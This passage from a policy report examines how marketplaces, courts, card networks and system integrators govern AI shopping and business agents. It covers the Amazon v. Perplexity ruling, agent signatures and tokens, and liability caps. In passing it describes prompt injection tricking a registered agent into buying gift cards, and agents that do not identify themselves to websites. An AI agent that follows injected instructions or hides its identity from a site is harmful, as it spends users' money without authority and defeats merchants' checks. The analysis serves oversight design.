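Microsoft's advice to vendors comes closer to addressing how agents behave. *Securing AI apps and agents on Microsoft Marketplace*, a post by Julio_Colon (2026), covers prompt injection and "excessive agency", where an agent has wider permissions than intended. It advises vendors to watch for unusual tool use after launch and to build in a way to pause an agent or withdraw its permissions. But the vendor would do this monitoring itself. The post presents good security as a way to make Microsoft's review go more smoothly, and does not list behavioural tests that an agent must pass.

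Microsoft also offers its business customers a registry called Agent 365, which it announced in November 2025. It lists the agents in a company, including some from other suppliers, and lets administrators restrict or block them. An administrator at the retailer might find that the marketing team had connected an agent to the order database without asking anyone, and block it. The registry is a useful check on identity and permission, but only if the retailer looks at the list. Even then, an agent with the right permissions can still refund the wrong people.

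Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs a similar shop for business software called AWS Marketplace, which opened a category for AI agents in July 2025. AWS scans sellers' uploaded software packages for malware and known vulnerabilities. The scan cannot cover an agent that runs on the seller's own servers, because the seller uploads no package. It would also miss a badly written instruction, such as one to refund any customer who complains twice.

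A marketplace's power to withdraw access may protect customers more than its entry check does. In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens (digital keys that let one program use another) from the company behind Drift, an AI chat product that many businesses had connected to Salesforce. Google's security researchers reported that the thieves had used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts, and the number of affected organisations eventually passed 700. On 20 August, Salesforce and Drift's owner cancelled all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed the product from its marketplace. This protected hundreds of businesses at once, including some that probably didn't know they were at risk, but the copying had started 12 days earlier, on 8 August.

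### Amazon v. Perplexity

Marketplaces control the agents that businesses install, but a shopper's agent can visit any online shop without being listed in a marketplace, so each website has to decide for itself whether to let it in. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, has become the main American test of whether a website can enforce that decision in court.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can search for products and buy them through the shopper's own Amazon account. In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had broken an earlier agreement. Perplexity had previously shopped through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which made returns difficult for customers. It had then agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms. Amazon noticed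 Comet's agent in the store in early August 2025. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reports that neither the letter nor Amazon's technical blocks kept Comet out.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November. Its central accusation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), was that Perplexity committed computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

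Amazon had a strong precedent. Power Ventures collected people's social media accounts in one place, and in 2016 a court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. Continuing after Facebook's warning letter counted as unauthorised access (Jones Day, 2026). If the same rule applied to Comet, Amazon could override a shopper's permission by sending a letter.

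The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, found the question close but thought Amazon was likely to win. On 9 March 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers the western states, put it on hold in the week it was due to begin.

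On 4 August a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges overturned the injunction. Their reasoning depended on how Comet works:

1. The browser runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon, as any browser does.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for using the site.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the shopper's browser, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

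The judges concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon's computers and uses the Assistant as a tool. The federal law penalises "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and they read "whoever" to mean people and companies, not software. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

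The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon might expose shoppers to prosecution for letting an agent use their own accounts, because the hacking law carries criminal penalties. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity on this point, called the outcome a win for journalists and researchers who study online platforms. They often need automated tools too, and a platform may have its own reasons for keeping them out.

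As evidence of harm, Amazon argued that the Assistant might not find a customer the best price or product. The judges considered this weak and abstract, and they found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. These findings don't show that Comet is safe, because the judges were deciding whether Amazon had proved enough to justify a temporary order, and nobody had measured how often the Assistant bought the wrong thing.

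### What can a website still do?

The judges deliberately kept the ruling narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their statement that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Amazon could win under contract or tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and they confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Cooley adds that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contacted the website directly, might still break the hacking laws.

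An older case suggests those other claims could succeed. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued the supplier of software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce concert tickets. Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds, even though, as Goldman reads the facts, the brokers operated the software. He also asks what happens to users if Perplexity is not responsible. Amazon could perhaps sue its own customers, who agreed to its terms, but few shops would want to do that.

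The decision also gives developers an incentive to send their agents' traffic through the shopper's computer. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents visit. Following this advice reduces a developer's legal risk, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to make mistakes, such as ordering the wrong shoes.

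The decision also doesn't require a website to admit agents. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to avoid some or all of its pages. Amazon has used the file against several of OpenAI's bots, but EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that it isn't legally binding and bots can ignore it. A website can also try to detect and block agents, which works better when they identify themselves.

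Amazon has continued to fight AI agents in court and to block them from its site. In August it asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing, according to MLex (2026), that website owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions" of AI agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest request on 10 September. Ten days later Amazon blocked Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from it. Users who asked Muse to shop there saw a message that the agent's access broke Amazon's conditions of use. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the block and the complaint both rely on contract law instead of hacking law. A headline from TechSpot's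 *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) suggests that Amazon will block Google's and OpenAI's agents next.

Some of Amazon's objections to Muse concern safety. It says that the agent does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because the agent uses them from secure storage without reading them. An outside security firm could fairly easily establish whether that is true. Amazon also has commercial reasons to object. It complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, and it has its own shopping assistant to protect. In *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

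A website that cared mainly about safety could set conditions for agents instead of banning them. For example, a shop could let agents search freely but email the customer to confirm any order above $200, much like the airline's consent check in Shavit and colleagues' plane-ticket example. Few other firms could ask the customer at that moment. But the shop has to know that it is dealing with an agent, and Amazon complains that both Comet and Muse failed to identify themselves as agents.

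### How do card networks recognise an agent?

Card networks are now building a way for agents to identify themselves. Mastercard's scheme is called Agent Pay, and Visa's includes the Trusted Agent Protocol. Both build on Web Bot Auth, a technical standard under which an agent proves its identity with a digital signature. Drawing on Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants that covers several networks, the process works roughly like this:

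1. **Registration.** The company behind the agent registers it with the network. The agent goes through a security review, and the network adds it to a list of trusted agents.
2. **Authorisation.** The shopper proves their identity to the agent's platform and authorises it to pay.
3. **Credential.** The platform obtains a token, a substitute for the card number that works only once or within set limits. The agent never sees the real number.
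4. **Recognition.** When the agent visits a shop's website, it signs its request with a secret key. The shop checks the signature and looks for the agent on the trusted list.
5. **Payment.** The agent hands over the token at checkout. The shop's payment processor converts it back into card details and sends the payment through the network as usual.
6. **Approval.** The bank that issued the card can see that a certified agent started the transaction, and decides whether to accept it.

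The signature in step 4 relies on a pair of keys, one that the agent keeps secret and one that the network publishes. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the shop rebuilds a short text from details of the request and uses the public key to test the signature against it. The test fails if someone has altered those details on the way or signed with a different key. A criminal's bot therefore can't pose as a registered agent without that agent's secret key.

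The signature shows who sent the request and that nobody changed it, but not whether the request was a good idea. If a malicious web page tricks a registered agent into ordering gift cards, the agent signs the order with its usual key, and the signature is valid. Visa's guide calls a correctly signed request trustworthy, which is true of its origin but not necessarily of the purchase.

If a token works once, at one shop, for up to $150, an agent that makes a mistake or is hijacked can lose at most $150 with it. The daily cap on the retailer's refund agent works in a similar way. A shopper who authorises a $5,000 token has much less protection.

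The networks also want to record what the shopper asked for. In March 2026 Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, which links the shopper's verified identity, the exact instructions to the agent and the outcome of the transaction. Each party sees only the part it needs. A shop could then compare an order with the instructions, and query a $140 pair of shoes if the shopper had set a limit of $100. The shop might also detect some prompt injection attacks, since an order for gift cards would not match a request for shoes. But Mastercard describes sharing this information between agents and shops as a future feature. The record would not help against the fraudulent shoe shop, because its $95 price was within the limit.

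### How many agents will use the schemes?

Mastercard writes that only registered agents can transact through its network. This is true of transactions that use the new agent tokens, but an agent like Comet works in the shopper's own browser and can check out with a card that the shop already has on file. On the network, this would look like any other online purchase. A rule that covered only registered agents would therefore miss some of the agents whose developers had taken the least care.

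The schemes are also new. In April 2026, Visa launched Intelligent Commerce Connect, which lets shops accept agent payments under several technical standards through one connection. Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, reports that it began as a pilot with a handful of partners. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT complete purchases, in September 2025 and dropped it in March 2026. ChatGPT now sends shoppers to the merchant's own site or app to pay. This restores a human approval step, though OpenAI apparently made the change for commercial reasons.

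Card networks have a commercial reason to make agents seem safe. A survey by Worldpay, the large payment processor where Suresh works, found that 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, but 95% had at least one concern. Half said that fraud protections would increase their trust. Networks therefore have some reason to remove agents that generate complaints, but they also have a reason to register as many agents as they can, because they earn fees from every purchase.

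European rules on "strong customer authentication" already impose a check that the payment networks do not. They often require people to confirm an online payment in two ways, for example with a password and a phone. According to Suresh, these rules as written can stop an agent from completing a purchase. Payment firms see this as a problem, but the rules also make a person look at the purchase before the money moves. Lawmakers could relax them for small purchases and keep them for large ones.

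### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

An owner who had to pay for an agent's mistakes would have a strong reason to prevent them, but payment networks have mostly not decided who pays. According to Suresh, the existing rules work fairly well for fraud, but there is no clear answer for disputes about what the shopper wanted.

| What happened | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card through a properly authenticated agent | Generally the bank that issued the card |
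| A registered agent misunderstands and buys the wrong item with an American Express card | American Express covers eligible cardholders, but the merchant's share is unclear |
| The same mistake with a Visa or Mastercard card | Undecided |
| A shopper falsely claims that the agent ignored instructions | Often the merchant, unless it can show what the shopper authorised |

In the last case, the merchant lacks proof of the shopper's instructions. Suresh writes that this makes the outcome of a dispute uncertain, and that card issuers tend to side with the cardholder. Regulation E, the American federal rule on disputed electronic transfers, doesn't help much either, because it treats a payment as either authorised or unauthorised. It has no category for a purchase that the customer requested but that turned out more expensive than they asked for.

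In April 2026, American Express introduced Agent Purchase Protection, which covers eligible cardholders for losses caused by a registered agent's error. It is the only one of these schemes in which a network promises to pay for bad behaviour by an authentic, authorised agent. American Express also issues most of its own cards, so it loses money if it registers unreliable agents, and it can see from claims which ones they are. AIUC's founders make the same argument about selling insurance alongside certificates, but here the firm that pays the claims also keeps the register. The protection creates some moral hazard, since cardholders may check an agent's purchases less carefully.

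Claims and complaints could become the networks' best evidence of how agents behave. Worldpay, which sells tools for this purpose, proposes to score each agent on its average order size, return rate and rate of chargebacks (payments reversed after a customer disputes them). A processor serves many shops, so it can follow one agent across all of them.

Dispute rates could quickly reveal a problem agent. Suppose, using made-up rates, that customers normally dispute 0.5% of agents' purchases but dispute 1.5% of one agent's. After 100 purchases, the worse agent would still have a 22% chance of no disputes. After 2,000, we would expect 10 disputes from an ordinary agent and 30 from the worse one. An ordinary agent would exceed 20 by chance only about twice in a thousand cases, so a network that saw more than 20 could be fairly sure that something was wrong. A popular agent might make 2,000 purchases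 in an hour.

The disputes would arrive more slowly, often weeks after the purchase. They would leave out mistakes that shoppers never notice, such as overpaying by $20, and include some complaints about problems the shop caused. But they would provide information about real purchases, which neither a marketplace review nor a signature does. Registration makes this possible, because without a reliable identity nobody could tell which agent had caused which dispute.

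The table gives a rough judgement of how far each control reaches.

| Control | Identity | Permission | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentExchange review | Yes, of the vendor | Finds some faulty access controls | No |
| Microsoft's agent registry | Yes, for agents it lists | Yes, if the customer sets limits | Not by itself |
| A website's block | Only if it can detect the agent | Enforces the site's refusal | No |
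| Signed requests | Yes | Partly | No |
| Limited tokens | Partly | Yes | Only caps the loss |
| Record of the shopper's instructions | Yes | Yes | Catches some mistakes |
| Dispute rates for each agent | Depends on registration | No | Partly, and only afterwards |

### What happened when card networks set security rules before?

Card networks have twice persuaded millions of merchants to adopt security measures that no general law required, once through contracts and once through liability for fraud.

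In 2004 the big card networks agreed on a shared standard for protecting card data, known as PCI DSS. Merchants must follow it under their contracts with the banks that process their card payments. The standard covers matters such as encryption, passwords and who may see card numbers. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, usually from an outside assessor, while small ones mostly fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. If a merchant fails to comply, a network can fine its bank, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant. In principle the network can also stop the merchant from taking cards, which few shops could survive.

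Even with such penalties available, many firms did not keep up the precautions. Verizon, which employs PCI assessors, regularly publishes figures on organisations that had previously met the standard. In 2016, 55% of those it checked between yearly assessments still met every requirement. The share fell to 28% in 2019 and recovered to 43% in 2020. Missing one requirement out of hundreds is not always dangerous, but the figures suggest that many firms prepare for the assessment and then let their precautions lapse.

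The American retailer Target passed its PCI assessment in September 2013. Two months later, thieves began stealing the details of about 40 million cards from its tills. After earlier breaches, a Visa executive had said that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. Even if true, this is weak evidence that the standard works, because investigators who search a breached company for a missing precaution will probably find one. There seems to be no good comparison of similar merchants with and without PCI requirements, so the standard's effect on fraud is uncertain.

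An agent marketplace would have even more of the same difficulty, since vendors can change agents much faster than most merchants change their payment systems. A network that wanted to require safe behaviour through its contracts would need tests it could repeat cheaply and without warning.

The other measure shifted liability for fraud. Before October 2015, the bank that issued an American card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a copy of it in a shop. Chips make cards much harder to copy, but shops had little reason to buy chip readers while banks bore the losses. The networks therefore made the shop's side pay for counterfeit fraud if the customer's card had a chip and the shop could only swipe it.

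The transaction record showed whether a shop had read the chip, so no inspector had to visit. Owners could also decide for themselves whether to buy a chip reader. A jeweller losing $3,000 a year to copied cards would gain from a $500 reader, while a café losing $20 could reasonably wait. Visa counted about 400,000 American merchant locations accepting chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in March 2019. Counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip readers fell by 87% over the same period.

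This effect is large, but the total cost of fraud did not fall. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud in online and other remote purchases rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping grew by about 15% that year, which explains some of the increase. Criminals who could no longer copy cards probably account for much of the rest, because a chip offers no protection when someone types a card number.

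The chip also checked only that the card was genuine. Most American banks did not ask for a PIN, so a thief could still use a stolen card. The new rule worked well against counterfeit cards, the one problem the chip could detect.

The change was hard on some merchants who tried to comply. Shops couldn't use the new readers until they had been certified, and a backlog of certifications built up. In 2016 a Florida grocery business sued the networks because it had bought the readers but still had to pay for fraud while it waited for certification. Petrol stations, where replacing the pumps was expensive, got extensions until 2021.

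Suresh reports that no equivalent shift exists yet for agents, but that EMVCo, which maintains the technical rules for chip cards, has set up a task force on agent payments. The networks could follow the chip-card precedent by charging a loss to whichever firm skipped a check. A shop would pay if it accepted an agent's order without verifying the signature, and the company behind the agent would pay if the agent spent $140 when the recorded limit was $100. Both failures are easy to establish from records, so developers would have a reason to enforce spending limits and shops would have a reason to verify signatures.

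Such a rule could also push careless developers towards agents that use saved cards and never register, much as chip cards pushed fraud online. It would also settle few disputes about an agent's judgement. For example, if a shopper asks for "something inexpensive", the network has no set limit to compare with the price.

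## Do system integrators decide how much autonomy agents get?

When a business hires a system integrator, the integrator's staff propose most of the settings that determine an agent's autonomy, and the client approves them. For example, a card network can reject a payment that exceeds a shopper's limit, but the integrator's staff usually choose the limit and connect the agent to software that enforces it.

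### Where a project fixes the agent's autonomy

OpenAI (2026) describes a typical project at its integration business, the OpenAI Deployment Company. Engineers first look for where AI could be most valuable and choose a few procedures with the client's managers. They then design, build, test and launch the system, connecting the model to the client's data, tools and controls. Zhao Ying, who summarised a Wall Street Journal report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, writes that OpenAI's projects last from months to years and that a team usually has one to five engineers.

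The most important choices come early. Anthropic's *Claude Certified Architect*, a course for integrators' staff, teaches that architects decide before any coding starts which work the model will do and where to put each control. The table applies the usual stages to the retailer's refund agent.

| Stage | What the integrator does | What it fixes for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Picks procedures with the client | Whether the agent drafts refunds or pays them |
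| Design | Chooses fixed steps or an agent that plans its own | Whether the agent can skip the returns policy |
| Connecting data and tools | Sets up credentials | Whether it can only create refunds or also change bank details |
| Approval steps | Sets thresholds and names reviewers | The $500 limit, and who sees larger refunds |
| Testing | Sets a pass mark | How many mistakes the retailer accepts at launch |
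| Handover | Passes on the settings and documents | Who can raise the limit later |

A practice question in Tutorials Dojo's *CCAR-P Claude Certified Architect Professional Study Guide* (2026) shows how much autonomy depends on the design stage. A retailer wants Anthropic's model, Claude, to read freight quotes, check them against its purchasing rules and recommend a carrier. The correct answer is a fixed sequence of three steps, in which software can check each result before the next step begins. Letting an agent plan its own steps is a wrong answer because the steps are already known, so more autonomy would only add cost and inconsistency. Most refund requests also follow known steps, so an integrator trained this way might decide that the retailer hardly needs an agent.

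Anthropic's course also teaches architects when to send a decision to a human reviewer for approval, based on the model's confidence, how reversible the decision is, and how serious a mistake would be. They also learn to build controls that "fail closed", so that if the check on a refund breaks down, the agent stops paying refunds instead of paying them unchecked.

On paper, the client decides how much autonomy an agent gets. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the supplier largely controls whether an agent behaves properly, but within permissions the customer sets, and that many contracts make the customer responsible for obeying the law. The law firm calls this a contradiction. A contract can't transfer every duty, however, because EU law assigns some to the provider of an AI system and others to its deployer.

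Good contracts record the approval steps. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) proposes that the vendor answer for defects in what it delivered and tested, and that the customer bear the risk if it changes the product without retesting or skips a required sign-off. Under such a contract, a retailer that raised its agent's limit from $500 to $2,000 without new tests would probably bear the resulting losses. Sprintlaw's *Risk allocation in customer contracts for UK AI automation agencies* advises small integrators to write down which systems they will connect, which tests the price includes and what the client must supply.

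The integrator may also stay after the launch, since companies hire integrators to operate agents as well as to build them, according to Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026). An integrator that still runs the agent in March would see the higher limit and could object to it, unlike one that handed everything over in January. There seem to be no figures on how often clients change the settings an integrator recommends, so its influence is hard to measure.

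### Developers become integrators

In February 2026 OpenAI formed multi-year partnerships with four consulting firms. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) help managers decide where to start with agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini also advise on strategy, but Fortune's *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini* (2026) reports that they do more of the practical work of connecting systems. Quinn, writing for the technology news site Digit, notes that all four firms had already made deals with OpenAI's rivals, such as Anthropic, Google and Mistral.

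Both developers then set up their own integrators. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), published on 4 May, announced a joint venture with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. The venture serves mid-sized companies that lack the staff to build and run such systems, so the retailer would be a natural client. In July, Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced that the venture would trade as Ode with Anthropic and be built around Fractional AI, an integrator the venture had acquired in May. Ode has since bought another integrator, Casper Studios.

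OpenAI launched its Deployment Company a week after Anthropic's announcement, with more than $4 billion and an agreement to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reports a second purchase in July, which brought the number of engineers into the hundreds.

OpenAI owns most of the Deployment Company and controls it. Anthropic's position in Ode looks weaker. CRN's *OpenAI Debuts $4B AI Services Company As Rival Anthropic Builds Its Own* cites reports that Anthropic would put in about $300 million of roughly $1.5 billion, or a fifth, though its share of the votes may differ. McKinsey and Capgemini have both invested in the Deployment Company, so the consultancies are not entirely separate from the developers.

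Integrators handle only part of the market. OpenAI counts more than a million business customers. The investors and consultancies behind the Deployment Company sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and the consultancies and integrators work with many thousands more. If 20,000 of OpenAI's business customers hired an integrator, they would be at most 2% of the total, although probably some of the largest. The share may also shrink as businesses learn to connect agents themselves, as Attewell found with earlier computing.

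### What developers require of integrators

AI developers already set standards, including some on safety, for the people who install their models. Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* describes four supervised exams, one for everyday users, one for software developers and two for architects. In the advanced architect exam, 14% of the marks are for governance, safety and risk management, including human approval of important decisions. Another 19% are for integration, which includes giving an agent no more access than it needs.

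An exam can show what someone knows, but it doesn't show how they set up a particular client's agent. It is also a fairly light test of safety. Anthropic describes a two-hour, closed-book, multiple-choice exam with a pass mark of 720 on a scale of 100 to 1,000. That mark seems to apply to the exam as a whole, so a candidate who did badly on governance might still pass. The certificate lasts 12 months, and anyone who renews on time takes a free, unsupervised assessment instead of the exam.

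The number of certified people also determines an integrator's tier. Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) gives the minimum requirements for each tier.

| Tier | Certified staff | Customers using Claude in production | Published customer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across at least three regions | 15 |

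None of these numbers measures safety. An integrator could give every client's agent administrator credentials and still reach the top tier if enough clients were satisfied. Any current certificate counts, including the one for everyday use. CRN's *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion* reports that Anthropic also considers the quality of deployments, but customer stories are the only measure of quality in the announced requirements.

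OpenAI's programme rewards selling more directly than Anthropic's, which rewards firms for bringing in new business separately from their tier. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) lists sales performance, technical capability, joint selling and deployment experience as the criteria for its three tiers. In *OpenAI Seeks 'Both Large And Small' Partners* (Haranas, 2026), OpenAI's head of partnerships says training has "a high technical bar". That training may well cover safeguards, but safety is not a separate criterion for the tiers.

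Either developer could change this without waiting for a law. Anthropic already checks each partner's standing every quarter. It could also review a random sample of the partner's deployments, with the clients' permission, and refuse to promote an integrator whose agents had more access than they needed.

### Would good practice spread?

The argument for relying on integrators is that they see the client's whole procedure and reuse their methods across projects. An engineer who learns on one project that a refund agent needs a daily cap can build the cap into every later one. OpenAI expects its Deployment Company to spread successful patterns this way. Ten of the largest integrators have promised Anthropic a combined 200,000 certified staff, so adding one topic to the certification exam could influence many projects.

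A bad method would spread just as easily. If an integrator's standard template put the daily cap in the agent's instructions instead of in code, a prompt injection attack that worked against one client might work against all of them. An insurer would see this as another source of correlated loss, even if the clients used different models.

Integrators are also paid to get agents running. One that persuades a client to abandon a dangerous project loses the remaining fees and gains no credit towards its tier. However, an agent that needs staff approval for large refunds still counts as a deployment, so an integrator has less reason to resist that kind of limit than to resist delaying a launch for more tests. It has more reason to resist the limit if approvals take so much staff time that the client saves little money, because that client is unlikely to provide a favourable customer story.

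An integrator owned by a developer may also favor that developer's model. Suppose tests show that OpenAI's model misreads the returns policy in one case out of 50, and a competitor's model does so in one case out of 500. An independent integrator could recommend the competitor. The Deployment Company, whose engineers connect OpenAI's models, would have a reason to keep OpenAI's model and try to work around the fault. CRN quotes an executive at CGI, an established integrator that works with both developers, who says clients should hire his firm because it doesn't depend on one vendor. His argument is sound, although it also helps him sell CGI's services.

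Engineers at a developer-owned integrator can learn about a model's weaknesses from the people who trained it. The integrator also has good reason to build carefully, because an accident at a well-known client would embarrass its parent company. But it isn't an independent judge of its own work, so a client with a lot at stake should have the finished agent tested by a firm that neither built it nor has a share in the developer.

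No one seems to have measured whether integrators reduce agents' failures or leave clients with stronger safeguards. The closest evidence is a single case that Zhao recounts. The Spanish bank BBVA had worked for months on a tool for analysing credit risk, but its accuracy was below 60%. An OpenAI engineer helped rebuild the tool, adding agents that check other agents' output, and accuracy rose to 80%.

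That is a large improvement, but BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, and its own team might have made progress without the engineer. An accuracy figure also doesn't show what the tool may do without approval. A tool that is wrong one time in five could be useful to a loan officer who checks its work but dangerous if it approves loans by itself.

Researchers could do better by comparing clients that an integrator served this year with similar clients still on a waiting list, counting wrongful refunds per thousand in each group. Anthropic says demand for Claude far exceeds what any one delivery method can supply, so some clients presumably have to wait. The study should also record the agents' spending limits, since an integrator might halve the error rate and then encourage the client to quadruple the limit.

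### Who bears the loss under the contract?

An integrator that had to pay for its clients' losses would have a strong reason to test their agents thoroughly, but contracts usually limit what a supplier pays. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) found that 97% of vendors' standard contracts limited the vendor's liability, and that 51% of those set the limit at twelve months' fees. Customers' standard contracts were much less generous to the vendor, and fewer than 3% started from the twelve-month figure. But almost 93% of negotiated contracts contained a cap.

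Those figures cover vendors in general. In more recent data from Common Paper, 96% of contracts for online software cap liability at an amount equal to the fees. An article for manufacturers on the legal site Mondaq describes the same pattern for AI, with the vendor's liability often capped at just the annual subscription. There seems to be no similar count for integrators' contracts.

Many contracts also exclude certain losses completely. Clifford Chance lists lost profits, lost data and indirect losses among the usual exclusions, though the law in some countries prevents suppliers from excluding liability for harms such as injuries caused by negligence. Customers may also lack a warranty that the product will work as its documentation describes. According to Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, only 17% of the AI contracts in one study included one,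 compared with 42% of contracts for online software.

Suppose the retailer pays its platform $60,000 a year and paid an integrator $150,000 to set up the refund agent. Each contract caps the provider's liability at that fee. The agent sends a thousand mistaken refunds of $499, totaling $499,000. If the platform is entirely to blame, it pays at most $60,000 and the retailer bears at least $439,000. If the integrator is to blame, the retailer bears at least $349,000. To recover anything, the retailer first has to prove whose fault it was, and according to the Mondaq article, one failure may involve the vendor, the client's own IT staff, its data suppliers and the integrator.

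The cap also affects how much testing the integrator will pay for. Imagine that an extra round of tests costs $20,000 and reduces the chance of this loss, through the integrator's own fault, from 10% to 2%. The expected savings are:

- for the integrator, 0.08 × $150,000 = $12,000
- for the retailer, 0.08 × $349,000 = $27,920

With these made-up numbers, the tests are worth doing because they save the two firms almost $40,000 together. But the integrator would lose $8,000 by paying for them itself, so it will probably leave them out unless the retailer asks. The retailer would gain even if it paid the full $20,000, but it can only ask for the tests if it knows that they exist and roughly what they prevent.

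A higher cap would give the integrator its own reason to run the tests. It would break even at:

$20,000 ÷ 0.08 = $250,000

Morgan Lewis suggests keeping the general cap for ordinary defects, which the vendor would first try to correct, and setting separate or higher caps for specific risks such as breaches of confidentiality. A retailer could ask for such a cap for payments the agent makes outside its limits, though the integrator would probably raise its price. A ten-person agency may be unable to pay $250,000, so the retailer should also check that the agency has professional liability insurance that doesn't exclude AI.

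## How are intermediaries bypassed, and what does gatekeeping cost?

A retailer that doesn't want to pay an integrator can subscribe to an AI company's agent and connect it to its own systems the same afternoon. An employee can do this without telling the retailer. Most of these routes avoid some intermediaries but not all.

| Route | What it usually avoids | What may still stop a harmful action |
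|---|---|---|
| Subscribing directly | Marketplaces and integrators | The developer, the payment processor |
| Using an unapproved tool at work | The employer's checks and the insurer's questions | The developer, access controls on the employer's data |
| Running an open-weight model privately | The developer as well | The payment processor, websites that block agents |
| Going uninsured or insuring yourself | Outside insurers | Platforms, the payment processor |
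| A developer's internal use | Nearly every intermediary | The developer's own controls |

An agent that moves money is hard to hide from every intermediary because somebody has to process the payment, but an agent that only reads customer records and writes emails may not depend on any intermediary.

### Buying straight from the developer

OpenAI's Codex began as a coding agent, but people now also use it for other office work. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users in June, over six times as many as in February. About a fifth were knowledge workers other than developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast.

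They also give the agent substantial tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that about 70% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and about a quarter had made one that would take more than eight hours. These estimates are rough because a model made them.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) notes that both companies sell directly and through cloud providers, which could set conditions of their own. Some organisations that use Codex will also have hired an integrator. For those that haven't, the developer does much of what a platform would otherwise do, such as choosing the default approval settings.

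### Tools the employer has not approved

In recent surveys, the share of workers who have used AI without approval ranges from about 34% to 71%, partly because the surveys ask different questions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. *1 in 3 professionals are using unauthorized AI on the job* (Balakrishnan, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters survey of 1,816 people in legal, accounting and compliance departments, about 34% of whom had used AI without approval. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* found that 71% of British employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% still did so every week.

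Most of these people were probably using chatbots. The figure that comes closest to measuring agent use is also one of the weakest. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* says that 29% of employees have used unapproved agents for work, but the survey behind it questioned 1,725 data security leaders, who are not typical employees. Microsoft also sells software for controlling agents.

Scans of developers' computers are more direct evidence. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer set-ups. Half had at least one MCP server, a program that gives an agent access to a tool or data source. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. But finding a server on a computer doesn't show that an agent used it, or that the employer had forbidden it.

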